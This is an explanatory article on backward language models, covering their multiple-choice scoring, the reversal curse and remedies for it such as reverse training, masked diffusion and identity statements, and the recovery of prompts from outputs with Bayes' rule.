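Zhang and colleagues devised a way to test a backward model on multiple-choice questions in the direction it was trained in. The model reads each option in turn and picks the one that makes the question most probable. They compared this with the usual method for forward models, which divides each option's log-probability given the question by the option's length and picks the option with the highest result.

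In all three pairs of models, the backward model did better on the same four of the eleven tests. The table gives the percentages for the 8-billion-parameter pair.

| Test | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| LogiQA | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| Social IQA | 44.6 | 43.5 |
| MMLU | 38.9 | 37.1 |
| MathQA | 28.8 | 25.3 |
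| WinoGrande | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| ARC | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| PIQA | 77.8 | 59.1 |
| HellaSwag | 71.6 | 49.2 |

The backward model's average is 43.8%, compared with 48.6% for the forward model. Its wins are also smaller than its worst losses.

Some of these differences come from the scoring method. Under Bayes' rule, a backward model's score for each option should include the option's prior probability, which is how probable it is before the question is known. Zhang and colleagues left the prior out because it usually lowered accuracy. For the 2-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, including it cut accuracy from 44.4% to 24.6%. But on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, including the prior and adjusting for length raised accuracy from 57.1% to 70.8%, close to the forward model's 74.5%.

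None of their scoring methods brought the backward model close to the forward one on HellaSwag. But a large deficit there isn't inevitable, since LEDOM was less than five points behind with different training data and a different scoring procedure.

### Why backward scoring sometimes wins

Zhang and colleagues consider three explanations: calibration, computational difficulty and uncertainty.

Calibration concerns how a forward model's score for an answer depends on the answer's wording. In the paper's example, the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat". A forward model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. It chooses "cat" because "dog" and "puppy" split the probability of the right animal. A backward model gives the question a probability of 0.9 after "dog" and 0.4 after "cat", so it chooses "dog".

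A forward model can also make this correction. In the example, the prior probability is 0.2 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". Dividing the forward probabilities by these priors gives 1.5 for "dog" and 0.67 for "cat", the same ratio as 0.9 to 0.4. Bayes' rule guarantees this agreement if both models are perfect. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the forward scores only for length, so their comparison doesn't show whether the backward models did better because of their direction or because the forward scoring ignored the prior.

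The large gain on TruthfulQA would fit the second possibility. TruthfulQA's wrong options include popular misconceptions, which are likely to have a high prior probability because people repeat them often.

Computational difficulty matters for multiplication and factoring, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that it explains most of the results, because the questions mainly require knowledge and basic reasoning.

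Their main hypothesis is that the better direction is the one in which the model is less uncertain. To estimate this, they had the forward model continue each question by ten tokens and the backward model write ten tokens before each answer, then measured how improbable the sampled tokens were. Lower uncertainty usually went with higher accuracy. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two of the four tests that the backward models won. The estimates are also rough because they use only one sample per case.

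The multiplication experiment gives the hypothesis mixed support. Many pairs of factors have the same product, so even a perfect backward model would be uncertain about the factors in m × n = p. Zhang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving the model n and scoring only m. Its measured uncertainty fell from 1.18 to 0.08 nats, but its accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 60.9%, a change within the margin of error. When the product was written first, the corresponding change raised the forward model's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%.

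The backward model had a more basic problem with the wrong options. It had never seen about three-quarters of the incorrect products in training, because no allowed pair multiplies to them. Given n and an incorrect product, it still produced the original m 30% of the time, compared with 82% for the correct product. It often treated a nearly correct product as correct. Scoring the question after each possible answer works only if the model gives the question a low probability after a false answer, and training on true equations didn't reliably teach it to do this.

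## What is the reversal curse, and is it the same effect?

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to use a fact in the opposite order from the one it appeared in during training. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can often say who Barrington is, but it can't say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. This large failure within one model is a different effect from the arrow of time, which is a small difference in average loss between two models. Each can exist without the other.

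### Invented people and real celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) and tested it on facts that no model could have seen before. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, with each description meant to fit only one person. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, by training it further on a small dataset of short documents, each stating one fact.

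The name always came first for 30 of the people, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third group of 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then tested the model on the first two groups with new wordings. The table gives the results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters.

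| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because an answer had to match the training text exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

A score of zero could hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name after a description with that of a random name. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the random name had the higher average log-probability. The smallest GPT-3 model still got none of the reversed questions right when the training data was increased to 100 facts per group, with 100 wordings of each.

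In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions instead of facts. Each instruction gave a question and the answer to use, with either the question or the answer first. The models answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly when the question came first in the instructions and fewer than 7% when the answer came first.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son.

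Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because they don't know what GPT-4's training data contained. They also kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so a lower score in the other direction was likely even without a reversal curse. GPT-4's training may also have discouraged it from revealing information about individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-1 models without such training were much better at naming the parent than the child.

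### Facts in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact that appears in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact into GPT-3's prompt in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked the model to restate it in the other order. Across four model sizes and both orders, accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight tests and 96.7% in the eighth. The curse therefore concerns facts stored in a model's weights, not the ability to reverse a sentence.

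Weaker models can fail to reverse a fact even when it is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave models a sentence about a father and son, followed by the beginning of the reversed sentence. GPT-2 strongly favoured the wrong name, but the problem was much smaller in Mistral-7B, a larger and newer model.

### Newer models

The curse persists in newer models when researchers control what the models learn. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three forward models on facts in one order and tested them in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of their datasets, averaged over three runs.

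| Facts in training | Qwen 2.5 (7B), same order | Qwen 2.5, opposite order | Qwen 3.5 (4B), same order | Qwen 3.5, opposite order | Llama 3.1 (8B), opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 89.9 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| Child, then parent | 89.0 | 1.4 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| General facts (T-REx) | 89.8 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Jeon and colleagues limited Qwen 3.5, a reasoning model, to 32 tokens of output, which left it little room to reason before answering. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found near-zero accuracy on reversed questions after fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on facts stated in one order.

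The gap is much smaller when researchers ask large commercial models about facts from their original training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, it was only about nine percentage points for GPT-5. Every model tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower recall on reverse questions, and the gap narrowed when the models could reason before answering. These models have probably seen many of the facts in both orders, so the test measures the practical harm from the curse more than the curse itself. Rare facts are the most vulnerable because they may appear in only one order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even trillions of tokens of training text don't solve the problem, because most things come up rarely.

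*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. This doesn't follow, because the answer options include the missing names. A model can start from each name and check whether the description fits, which is the order it learned. We would therefore expect equal scores on multiple choice even if models stored each fact in only one direction.

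### Why a training step teaches only one order

A very small model shows how the curse can arise. It reads one token and predicts the next. Each token x has an input vector eₓ and an output vector uₓ, and a matrix W turns them into scores. The score of b after a is

s(b | a) = e_a · W · u_b

The model converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Suppose it now trains on the sequence "a b". One step of gradient descent on the loss −ln P(b | a) changes the matrix by

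ΔW = η · e_a (u_b − ū)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives after a. The step thus adds a multiple of e_a u_bᵀ, which raises the score of b after a, and subtracts a term that lowers the scores of b's competitors. For any two tokens x and y, the score of y after x changes by

Δs(y | x) = η · (eₓ · e_a) · (u_y · (u_b − ū))

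Suppose that all input vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal (the dot product of any two different ones is zero), and that the same is true of the output vectors. The score of b after a then rises by η · (1 − P(b | a)). For the score of a after b, x = b and y = a, so the first bracket becomes e_b · e_a, which is zero, and the score doesn't change.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, all scores starting at zero and η = 1, one step raises P(b | a) from 0.25 to 0.48 and leaves P(a | b) at 0.25. Jeon and colleagues prove for the two-token case that, with continued training on the same sequence, P(b | a) approaches 1 while P(a | b) stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary.

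The vectors overlap in real models, but this doesn't necessarily raise the score of a after b. If only the input vectors of a and b overlap positively, that score falls slightly, because a is one of b's competitors in that step. The score rises only if a's output vector is also more similar to b's output vector than to the average ū.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, followed a model of this kind through the whole of training. They used random vectors, which are almost orthogonal if they have enough dimensions. The training data contained many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. If L is the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing order, then with high probability, at every time t,

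L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

With enough dimensions, ε can be arbitrarily close to zero. If ε = 0.01, for example, training that cuts the forward loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of its own. Training on other pairs in both directions doesn't help the model reverse a pair that appeared in only one.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions. Ma and colleagues prove one for a version that trains two of the layer's matrices separately instead of treating their product as one matrix. When asked in reverse, their trained model gives the right answer the same score as each wrong answer of the same kind.

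Deeper networks could in principle escape this. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. The model learned its training data almost perfectly, but averaged over ten runs, it did no better than chance on the missing order of the 60 pairs.

A training loss that treated both orders alike would avoid the problem, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained on "John is tall" might then also learn "tall is John". They also show that the weakness affects chains of links. If their one-layer transformer learns that A leads to B and, separately, that B leads to C, it still can't go directly from A to C. In both cases, the model learns only the links it was trained on, not the ones that follow from them.

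### Searching biographies in reverse

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, independently found the curse in models they trained from scratch, so it isn't a side effect of fine-tuning. They wrote artificial biographies of 100,000 people, which always gave the name first, followed by the birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. For half of the people, the models also trained on reverse questions, which ask for the name from the other details, and their answers. This made the form of the question familiar before the models were tested on the other half.

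Accuracy was close to zero, even when a question listed all six details and asked only for the first name. It remained close to zero when each person had five biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. Larger models and datasets gave the same result. Accuracy rose only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence, it produced the next one correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible by writing down the number of the given verse, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after verses in online text. Reasoning can therefore work around the curse without removing it.

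Berglund and colleagues also cite evidence from ordinary pretraining. Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated how much individual training examples affect the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the same order as the test sentence had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. The same was true of translation from English to Mandarin.

### Do models understand inverse relations?

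A model could fail to reverse "A is the father of B" for two reasons. It may not have learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations, or it may be unable to get from the second name to the first. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) separated these two causes.

They generated text from knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts of the form "person, relation, person", and trained small GPT-2-style models on it from scratch. For many invented families the text stated each relation both ways, so the models could learn how "father" and "son" are connected. For the test families it stated only one way. After "A is the father of B", the researchers could ask two informative questions:

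| Question | Answer | Requires the inverse relation | Order of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | Same as in training |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Opposite |

With suitable amounts of training, the models answered more than 95% of questions like the first correctly. They did far worse on questions like the second, which use the same relation word as the training text. They had therefore learned the inverse relation, and the order of the names caused their errors. Results were similar for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse word to learn.

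The training text also stated each person's job in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". On these facts the models did almost equally well in either direction. Zhu and colleagues blame an order bias in left-to-right generation, but the job results suggest a narrower cause, which is that the models had seen the other facts in only one order.

The researchers used small models and simple sentences, mostly with one run per setting, and didn't test the difference between orders in a model pretrained on ordinary text. An ordinary pretrained GPT-2 completed only 6% to 8% of reversed relations correctly when the original was in the prompt. After further training on 50,000 of the generated families, it completed about 99% correctly. A model can thus learn to reverse a fact in the prompt as a general rule and apply that rule to people it has never seen.

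### "B is A" is not always a valid inverse

The usual summary of the reversal curse, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is loose. Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping the two sides of a sentence doesn't always give a statement that follows from it. A model that reversed everything it read would therefore make new mistakes. For example, "Tom is the parent of John" implies "John is the child of Tom", not "John is the parent of Tom". Similarly, "Mary is a doctor" gives no reason to answer "Mary" when someone asks for the name of a doctor.

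A low score on reversed questions is evidence of the curse only if the training fact determines the answer. The descriptions that Berglund and colleagues invented meet this condition because each was meant to fit one person. Their celebrity test meets it less well because a parent may have several children, so they allowed ten attempts. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions gave only a birth date, which several people may share, but a model that could search in reverse should still have been right sometimes.

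### How the curse differs from the arrow of time

Researchers measure the arrow of time by comparing two models on the same text, and the reversal curse by comparing one model's answers to two questions. "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, so the chain rule doesn't connect their probabilities. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the arrow concerns token reversal and the curse concerns logical reversal.

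The two effects also differ greatly in size. In the matched pairs of models with at least 405 million parameters, the backward loss was higher by less than 0.1 nats per token. In the 24-layer experiment, the model gave the right token a probability close to 1 in the trained order and no more than about 1/800, the chance level for its 800-token vocabulary, in the reverse order. That is a difference of about 6.7 nats or more on a single token.

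The reversal curse also occurs equally in both directions. In the experiment with invented people, models that learned facts with the name first could not get from description to name, and when they learned facts with the description first, they failed just as completely to get from name to description. The arrow of time, by contrast, has a consistent direction, with forward models doing better than backward ones in all eleven languages tested.

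The reversal curse can occur without an arrow of time. In a language of 1,000 equally likely pairs of invented names, where each name is one token long and appears in only one pair, a forward model that has learned the pairs has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on the first name and none on the second. A backward model has the same loss on the second name and none on the first. The two tasks are equally hard to learn, so there is no arrow of time. But a forward model given the second name of a pair can only guess the first.

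The arrow of time can appear without the reversal curse. If a training text states every fact in both orders, like the job facts in the knowledge-graph study, a forward model can learn to recall each fact from either side, so it has no reversal curse. If the text also has lines in which a random string of bits comes before a transformed copy that is easy to compute but hard to undo, the forward model still has a lower loss than a backward model.

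The curse is also unlikely to explain much of the arrow in ordinary text, because it affects backward models too. Suppose a forward and a backward model are both trained on "A is B" and then tested on "B is A". The forward model has to predict A from B, but it has learned only to predict B from A. The backward model reads A first and has to predict B, but it has learned only to predict A from B. Both models therefore have a high loss on the test sentence, and much of it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The cancellation may not be exact, since a name can be harder to guess than a description, and none of these experiments measured the remaining difference.

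## What removes the reversal curse, and does backward training do it?

Several methods greatly reduce the reversal curse. Most of them train the model to predict the first name in a sentence from the words after it. Adding reversed text to a forward model's training does this if the words within each name stay in their normal order. A model trained only backwards probably has the curse the other way round, although nobody seems to have published a direct test.

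### Reversing the text but not the names

In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues proposed reverse training, which uses every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed. The model learns the reversed text like a second language, which it can recognise by its syntax.

A model trained on word-reversed text still has to answer questions in normal English, including names. Reversing the words of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and a model that has learned to produce this still can't begin an answer with "Mary". Golovneva and colleagues therefore tried two methods that leave stretches of text in normal order. One detects names and keeps each one whole. The other cuts the text at random into segments of up to k tokens and reverses only the order of the segments.

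The first test of these methods used facts about made-up entities, each named by a string of code words. The training data stated every fact in one order and half of them in the reverse order too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the reversals left out of the training data.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
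| Plus text reversed word by word | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Plus reversed text with whole names | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plus reversed segments, k = 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Plus reversed segments, k = 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On the artificial biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li had used to find the curse, word-by-word reversal let the model recall 99.3% of last names from the other details, but no full names. The last name comes first in a reversed name, so the model could produce it directly. When reversal kept names whole, the model recalled 99.0% of full names but only 0.3% of last names on their own, because it had to write the first name before the last. No method worked when the question gave only a birth date.

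The gains were much smaller in ordinary pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters, either on 2 trillion tokens of normal text or on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. Given a parent and ten attempts, the model trained on normal text named the celebrity child 3.9% of the time. Token-by-token reversal gave the same score, random-segment reversal gave 6.6%, and keeping names whole in 5% of the reversed text gave 10.4%. The reversed text did little harm to other abilities. The random-segment model averaged 48.8% across nine standard tests, compared with 49.4% for the model trained on normal text.

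### Reordering phrases

The best unit to keep whole when reordering text depends on what the model has to recall. In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a second language model to cut each sentence into short meaningful phrases. They then trained LLaMA-7B on the phrases in their original, reversed or random order, each a third of the time, and marked the reordered sentences with tags.

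They first checked what causes the curse by training four models on 1,513 pairs of celebrities and parents, with either the child or the parent named first and either "child" or "father/mother" as the relation word. Every model scored below 10% when the question gave the names in the opposite order, whichever relation word the question used. Adding worked examples of reversing a fact to the prompt hardly helped, and neither did training on text reversed token by token, which left every opposite-order score below 19%.

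Reordering phrases raised these scores to between 63% and 97%. On invented people, accuracy at naming a person from a description rose from 0% to 100%. On question-and-answer pairs shown with the answer first in training, accuracy rose from 3% to 87%, while accuracy in the trained order fell from 100% to 90%. Reordering phrases also worked better than reordering pieces of fixed length. On the same reversed questions, accuracy was 52% with five-word pieces and 10% with single words.

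Both methods train the model on the missing order, so neither gives it a general ability to infer a reversed fact. They can also teach false reversals. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Factorization Curse* with chains in which A is related to B and B to C. When asked about B, a model trained on unmarked text with reversed names confused A with C 44% of the time. Putting markers around the reversed text eliminated these errors.

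### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models have no fixed reading order. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

Kitouni and colleagues tested a closely related masked method on pairs of two-token keys and values. It recalled each from the other 100% of the time. A forward model trained on both normal and token-reversed text recalled no keys from values, whereas Golovneva and colleagues got 95.8% with two-word names in a similar task. On artificial biographies, the masked method recovered 68% of full names from a birth date alone, although this took many times more training than the forward direction.

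Varying the share of hidden tokens matters. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share, often 15%, so they rarely have to predict a long name without seeing part of it. In the key-value test, a model of this kind scored only 21% in one direction and 22% in the other.

Training a model to fill any gap is not enough to show that it can answer reversed questions, as Jeon and colleagues point out in a February 2026 analysis. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A in a position before B. Answering the reversed question, "B is ___", requires predicting A in a position after B, which the model has not been trained to do.

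They explain the transfer with a one-layer model. If B is visible at position j, its contribution to the score of A at hidden position i is

αᵢⱼ · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored number that measures how strongly B supports A as the answer, and it doesn't depend on position. The attention weight αᵢⱼ determines how much of this support reaches position i. A training step on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B) and lowers the corresponding number for every wrong answer. The reversed question uses the same Y(A, B), so the step also helps the model answer that question, as long as the hidden position still attends to B.

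To succeed in the opposite order from training, a model needs a positional encoding that affects attention but not the content that attention passes on. To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in one order, changing only the encoding. All of them scored at least 98% in the trained order. In the opposite order, the model with an encoding that adds position to the content scored 11.5%. The model with RoPE, the usual choice in large models, scored 43.1%, and the one with ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty to attention, scored 99.8%. A one-layer forward model scored zero.

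They then fine-tuned two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), on the same facts, stated in only one order, that they had used for their forward models. None of the forward models had scored above 16% when tested in the opposite order.

| Facts in training | LLaDA, same order (%) | LLaDA, opposite order (%) | Dream, same order (%) | Dream, opposite order (%) |
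|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 76.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| Child, then parent | 87.7 | 43.7 | 83.0 | 54.0 |
| General facts (T-REx) | 92.3 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 35.0 |

The curse is therefore much weaker in these models, but it hasn't gone. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes what remains. After training on sentences of the form "A's parent is B", LLaDA correctly answered 92.0% of questions in that form but only 46.7% of questions such as "Who is B's child?" The second figure is close to the 43.7% in the table, so the two papers differ more in emphasis than in findings.

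Some of the failures that He and colleagues report have little to do with order. The same model scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the trained order but changes the wording. Their results on companies and chief executives are stronger evidence of a reversal curse. After training with the company first, LLaDA scored 77.8% on a reworded question in the same order and less than 0.4% on questions in the opposite order. The one-layer theory doesn't predict how much transfer will occur, so it can't explain why the model did so much worse on these facts than on those about parents and children.

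The remedy from He and colleagues hides whole names at once and adds some reversed facts and exercises on inverse relations. It raised the parent-child score from 46.7% to 49.8%. The chief-executive scores also rose, but stayed below 3%. The reversed facts covered 200 of the 1,513 parent-child pairs, and the test appears to include those pairs, so they could account for the whole parent-child gain.

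### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues proposed the identity bridge in February 2026 to reduce the reversal curse. Unusually, it helps an ordinary forward model without showing it any fact in the opposite order. It adds statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice."

Their explanation concerns which solution training prefers when several fit the data. In their one-layer model, a matrix holds a score for each answer given each person in the question. Training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of complexity) that still gives the right answers. A simplified case with one couple shows the effect. Suppose that the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob:

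| Answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 0 |

The entry x is the score the model needs to name Bob's wife. The nuclear norm of this matrix is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reversed question. The identity statements change the two zeros to ones. The norm is then √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so the lowest-norm matrix that fits the data now includes the reversed fact.

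Ma and colleagues prove a general version for a one-layer transformer. They assume the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which idealises what a model might learn in pretraining.

In a real language model, the plain version failed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 invented couples. With "The name of Alice is Alice" in the data, it never learned the reversed facts, and it often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. They got better results with three kinds of statement:

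- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model can connect "Alice's husband" with "Bob" because both have the name Bob, and then apply what it has learned about the wife of one to the other. Accuracy on "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%, and a similar set of parent-child statements worked about equally well. Accuracy fell sharply with longer names, from almost 100% when each name was a one-token number to about 10% when names had three tokens.

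The experiment shows that forward models can avoid the reversal curse. Its method is less useful as a remedy, because anyone who can write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" for every fact could write "Bob's wife is Alice" instead.

### One fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions might have stored one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts, one for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry looked for evidence of each in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026). They compared a BERT-style masked model with a forward model that saw a partly hidden copy of each sentence and then had to write it out in full. The training data stated many other facts in both orders, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible.

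Both methods worked to some extent, while accuracy with ordinary forward training stayed near zero. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the first name in the sentence "A > B". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on reversed questions.

| Data | Masked model | Forward model with hidden copy | Either model, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
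| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The first two columns don't rank the methods fairly on the last two datasets, because the masked model there was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the forward model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The last column is more informative, because the models answered reversed questions only if training had made them predict A from the rest of the sentence.

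The masked model also failed in the other direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid B during training, the model couldn't complete "A > ___", although B was visible in every training example. The model needed training in each direction, which suggests that it stores two facts rather than one.

A model's internal state when answering "A > ___" was also far from its state when answering "B < ___". A linear classifier couldn't reliably tell from the step between two facts whether one was the reverse of the other. It confused reverses with unrelated facts in the forward model, and mainly with facts about the same entity in the masked model.

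This second kind of evidence is weaker because the model is about to output B in one case and A in the other, so the two states would probably differ even if they drew on a single stored fact. The researchers also acknowledge that a linear test can't rule out a more complicated link between the two states.

Their conclusion fits the one-layer theory of masked diffusion. In that model, Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are different numbers. Hiding A trains the first and hiding B trains the second, so a masked model learns both from the sentence "A is B". It can use each in either word order, but it doesn't derive one from the other.

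A model that stores two facts can still learn when the reversed answer applies. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the successful models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than an association between the two words.

### Does a backward model escape the curse?

Yin and colleagues say that LEDOM, their backward model, "naturally resolves" the reversal curse. Their evidence is one example, in which LEDOM was given the ending "is the author of Harry Potter" and wrote "J.K. Rowling" in front of it.

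A forward model trained only on "J.K. Rowling is the author of Harry Potter" would struggle to name the author when given the book. This is the easy direction for a backward model, which reads the sentence from the end and so learns to predict "J.K. Rowling" from "is the author of Harry Potter". The equivalent task for a forward model is completing "J.K. Rowling is the author of". Even a test in the hard direction would be weak evidence that backward training removes the reversal curse, because web text states this fact many times in both orders.

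The opposite question is hard for a backward model. Suppose it trains only on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Given the ending "is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", it should be able to produce the name. Given the ending "is a film by Daphne Barrington", it has to produce the title, but it was never trained to predict the title from the name.

The theory of the curse supports this prediction. Training a backward model on "a b" is the same computation as training a forward model on "b a". The proofs for simple forward models therefore apply with the two tokens swapped. The backward model's probability of b given a would stay at chance.

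Experiments on forward models also give little reason to expect backward models to avoid the reversal curse. In tests by Guo and colleagues, models had trouble recalling parent-child pairs in the reverse of the order they were trained on, whether the child or the parent came first.

Yin and colleagues themselves assume this one-sidedness when they attribute LEDOM's low trivia scores to the usual order of names and descriptions. A model that had overcome the reversal curse wouldn't depend on the order in this way.

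Yin and colleagues also suggest, more plausibly, that combining the two directions would give a more symmetrical command of language. After training on "A is B", a forward model could supply B when given A, and a backward model could supply A when given B. The backward model wouldn't need names kept whole in its training text, because it also writes its answers in reverse. But someone would have to send each question to the right model. Training one network in both directions isn't enough, since Kitouni and colleagues found no backward recall in networks trained on equal amounts of left-to-right and right-to-left prediction.

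A direct and inexpensive test would be to fine-tune LEDOM on the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' original experiments, with the name always first, and then ask it for both the names and the descriptions. If backward training mirrors the curse, LEDOM will recall the names from the descriptions but not the descriptions from the names.

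## How can a backward model recover a prompt from an output?

A backward model recovers a prompt by taking the output and predicting the tokens before it, starting with the prompt's last token. The result is a likely prompt, but not necessarily the original one. For example, thousands of questions have the answer "Paris", so the answer alone doesn't show which one someone asked.

### Bayes' rule for prompts

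Bayes' rule gives the probability of each prompt once we know the output:

P(prompt | output) = P(output | prompt) · P(prompt) / P(output)

The prior, P(prompt), is how likely the prompt was before anyone saw the output. The likelihood, P(output | prompt), is how likely the model is to give this output in reply to the prompt. Together they determine the posterior, P(prompt | output). P(output) is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect which prompt has the highest posterior.

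Suppose a model has answered "Paris" and only three prompts are possible. The numbers here are made up.

| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood of "Paris" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10⁻⁹ | 0.80 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57% |
| Name a city in Europe. | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 43% |
| capitale]] Eiffel== Seine the | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | almost 0% |

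The gibberish has the highest likelihood because its words are all associated with Paris, so a search that maximises only the likelihood would choose it. But hardly anyone would type it. Its log-likelihood is only 0.17 nats higher than that of the question about France, while its log-prior is about 37 nats lower.

A longer output gives the likelihood more influence. If the model had written three paragraphs about Paris as the capital of France, the request for a European city would become much less probable, because that request would rarely lead to such a reply.

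### Where gibberish prompts come from

A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them unreadable. If even a tiny fraction of the unreadable strings make the output more likely than any natural question does, a search that maximizes only that likelihood will probably return one of them.

*Unnatural language processing* (2023) gives an example in which OPT-1.3b, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, had to name the continent of a place. The prompt "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", with the place as X and the answer as Y, worked better than "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unintelligible substitutes for many natural prompts. These substitutes also worked on other models, so they don't depend entirely on one network's quirks.

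Gibberish prompts often contain recognisable clues to the text they produce. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that they contain related words, such as "wiki" for Wikipedia text and "title" for news headlines. It also reports that, for some models, gibberish prompts made the desired text more probable than natural prompts did. In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues studied six models and found that the last token of such a prompt is often intelligible and strongly affects the output.

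### Sampling from the posterior

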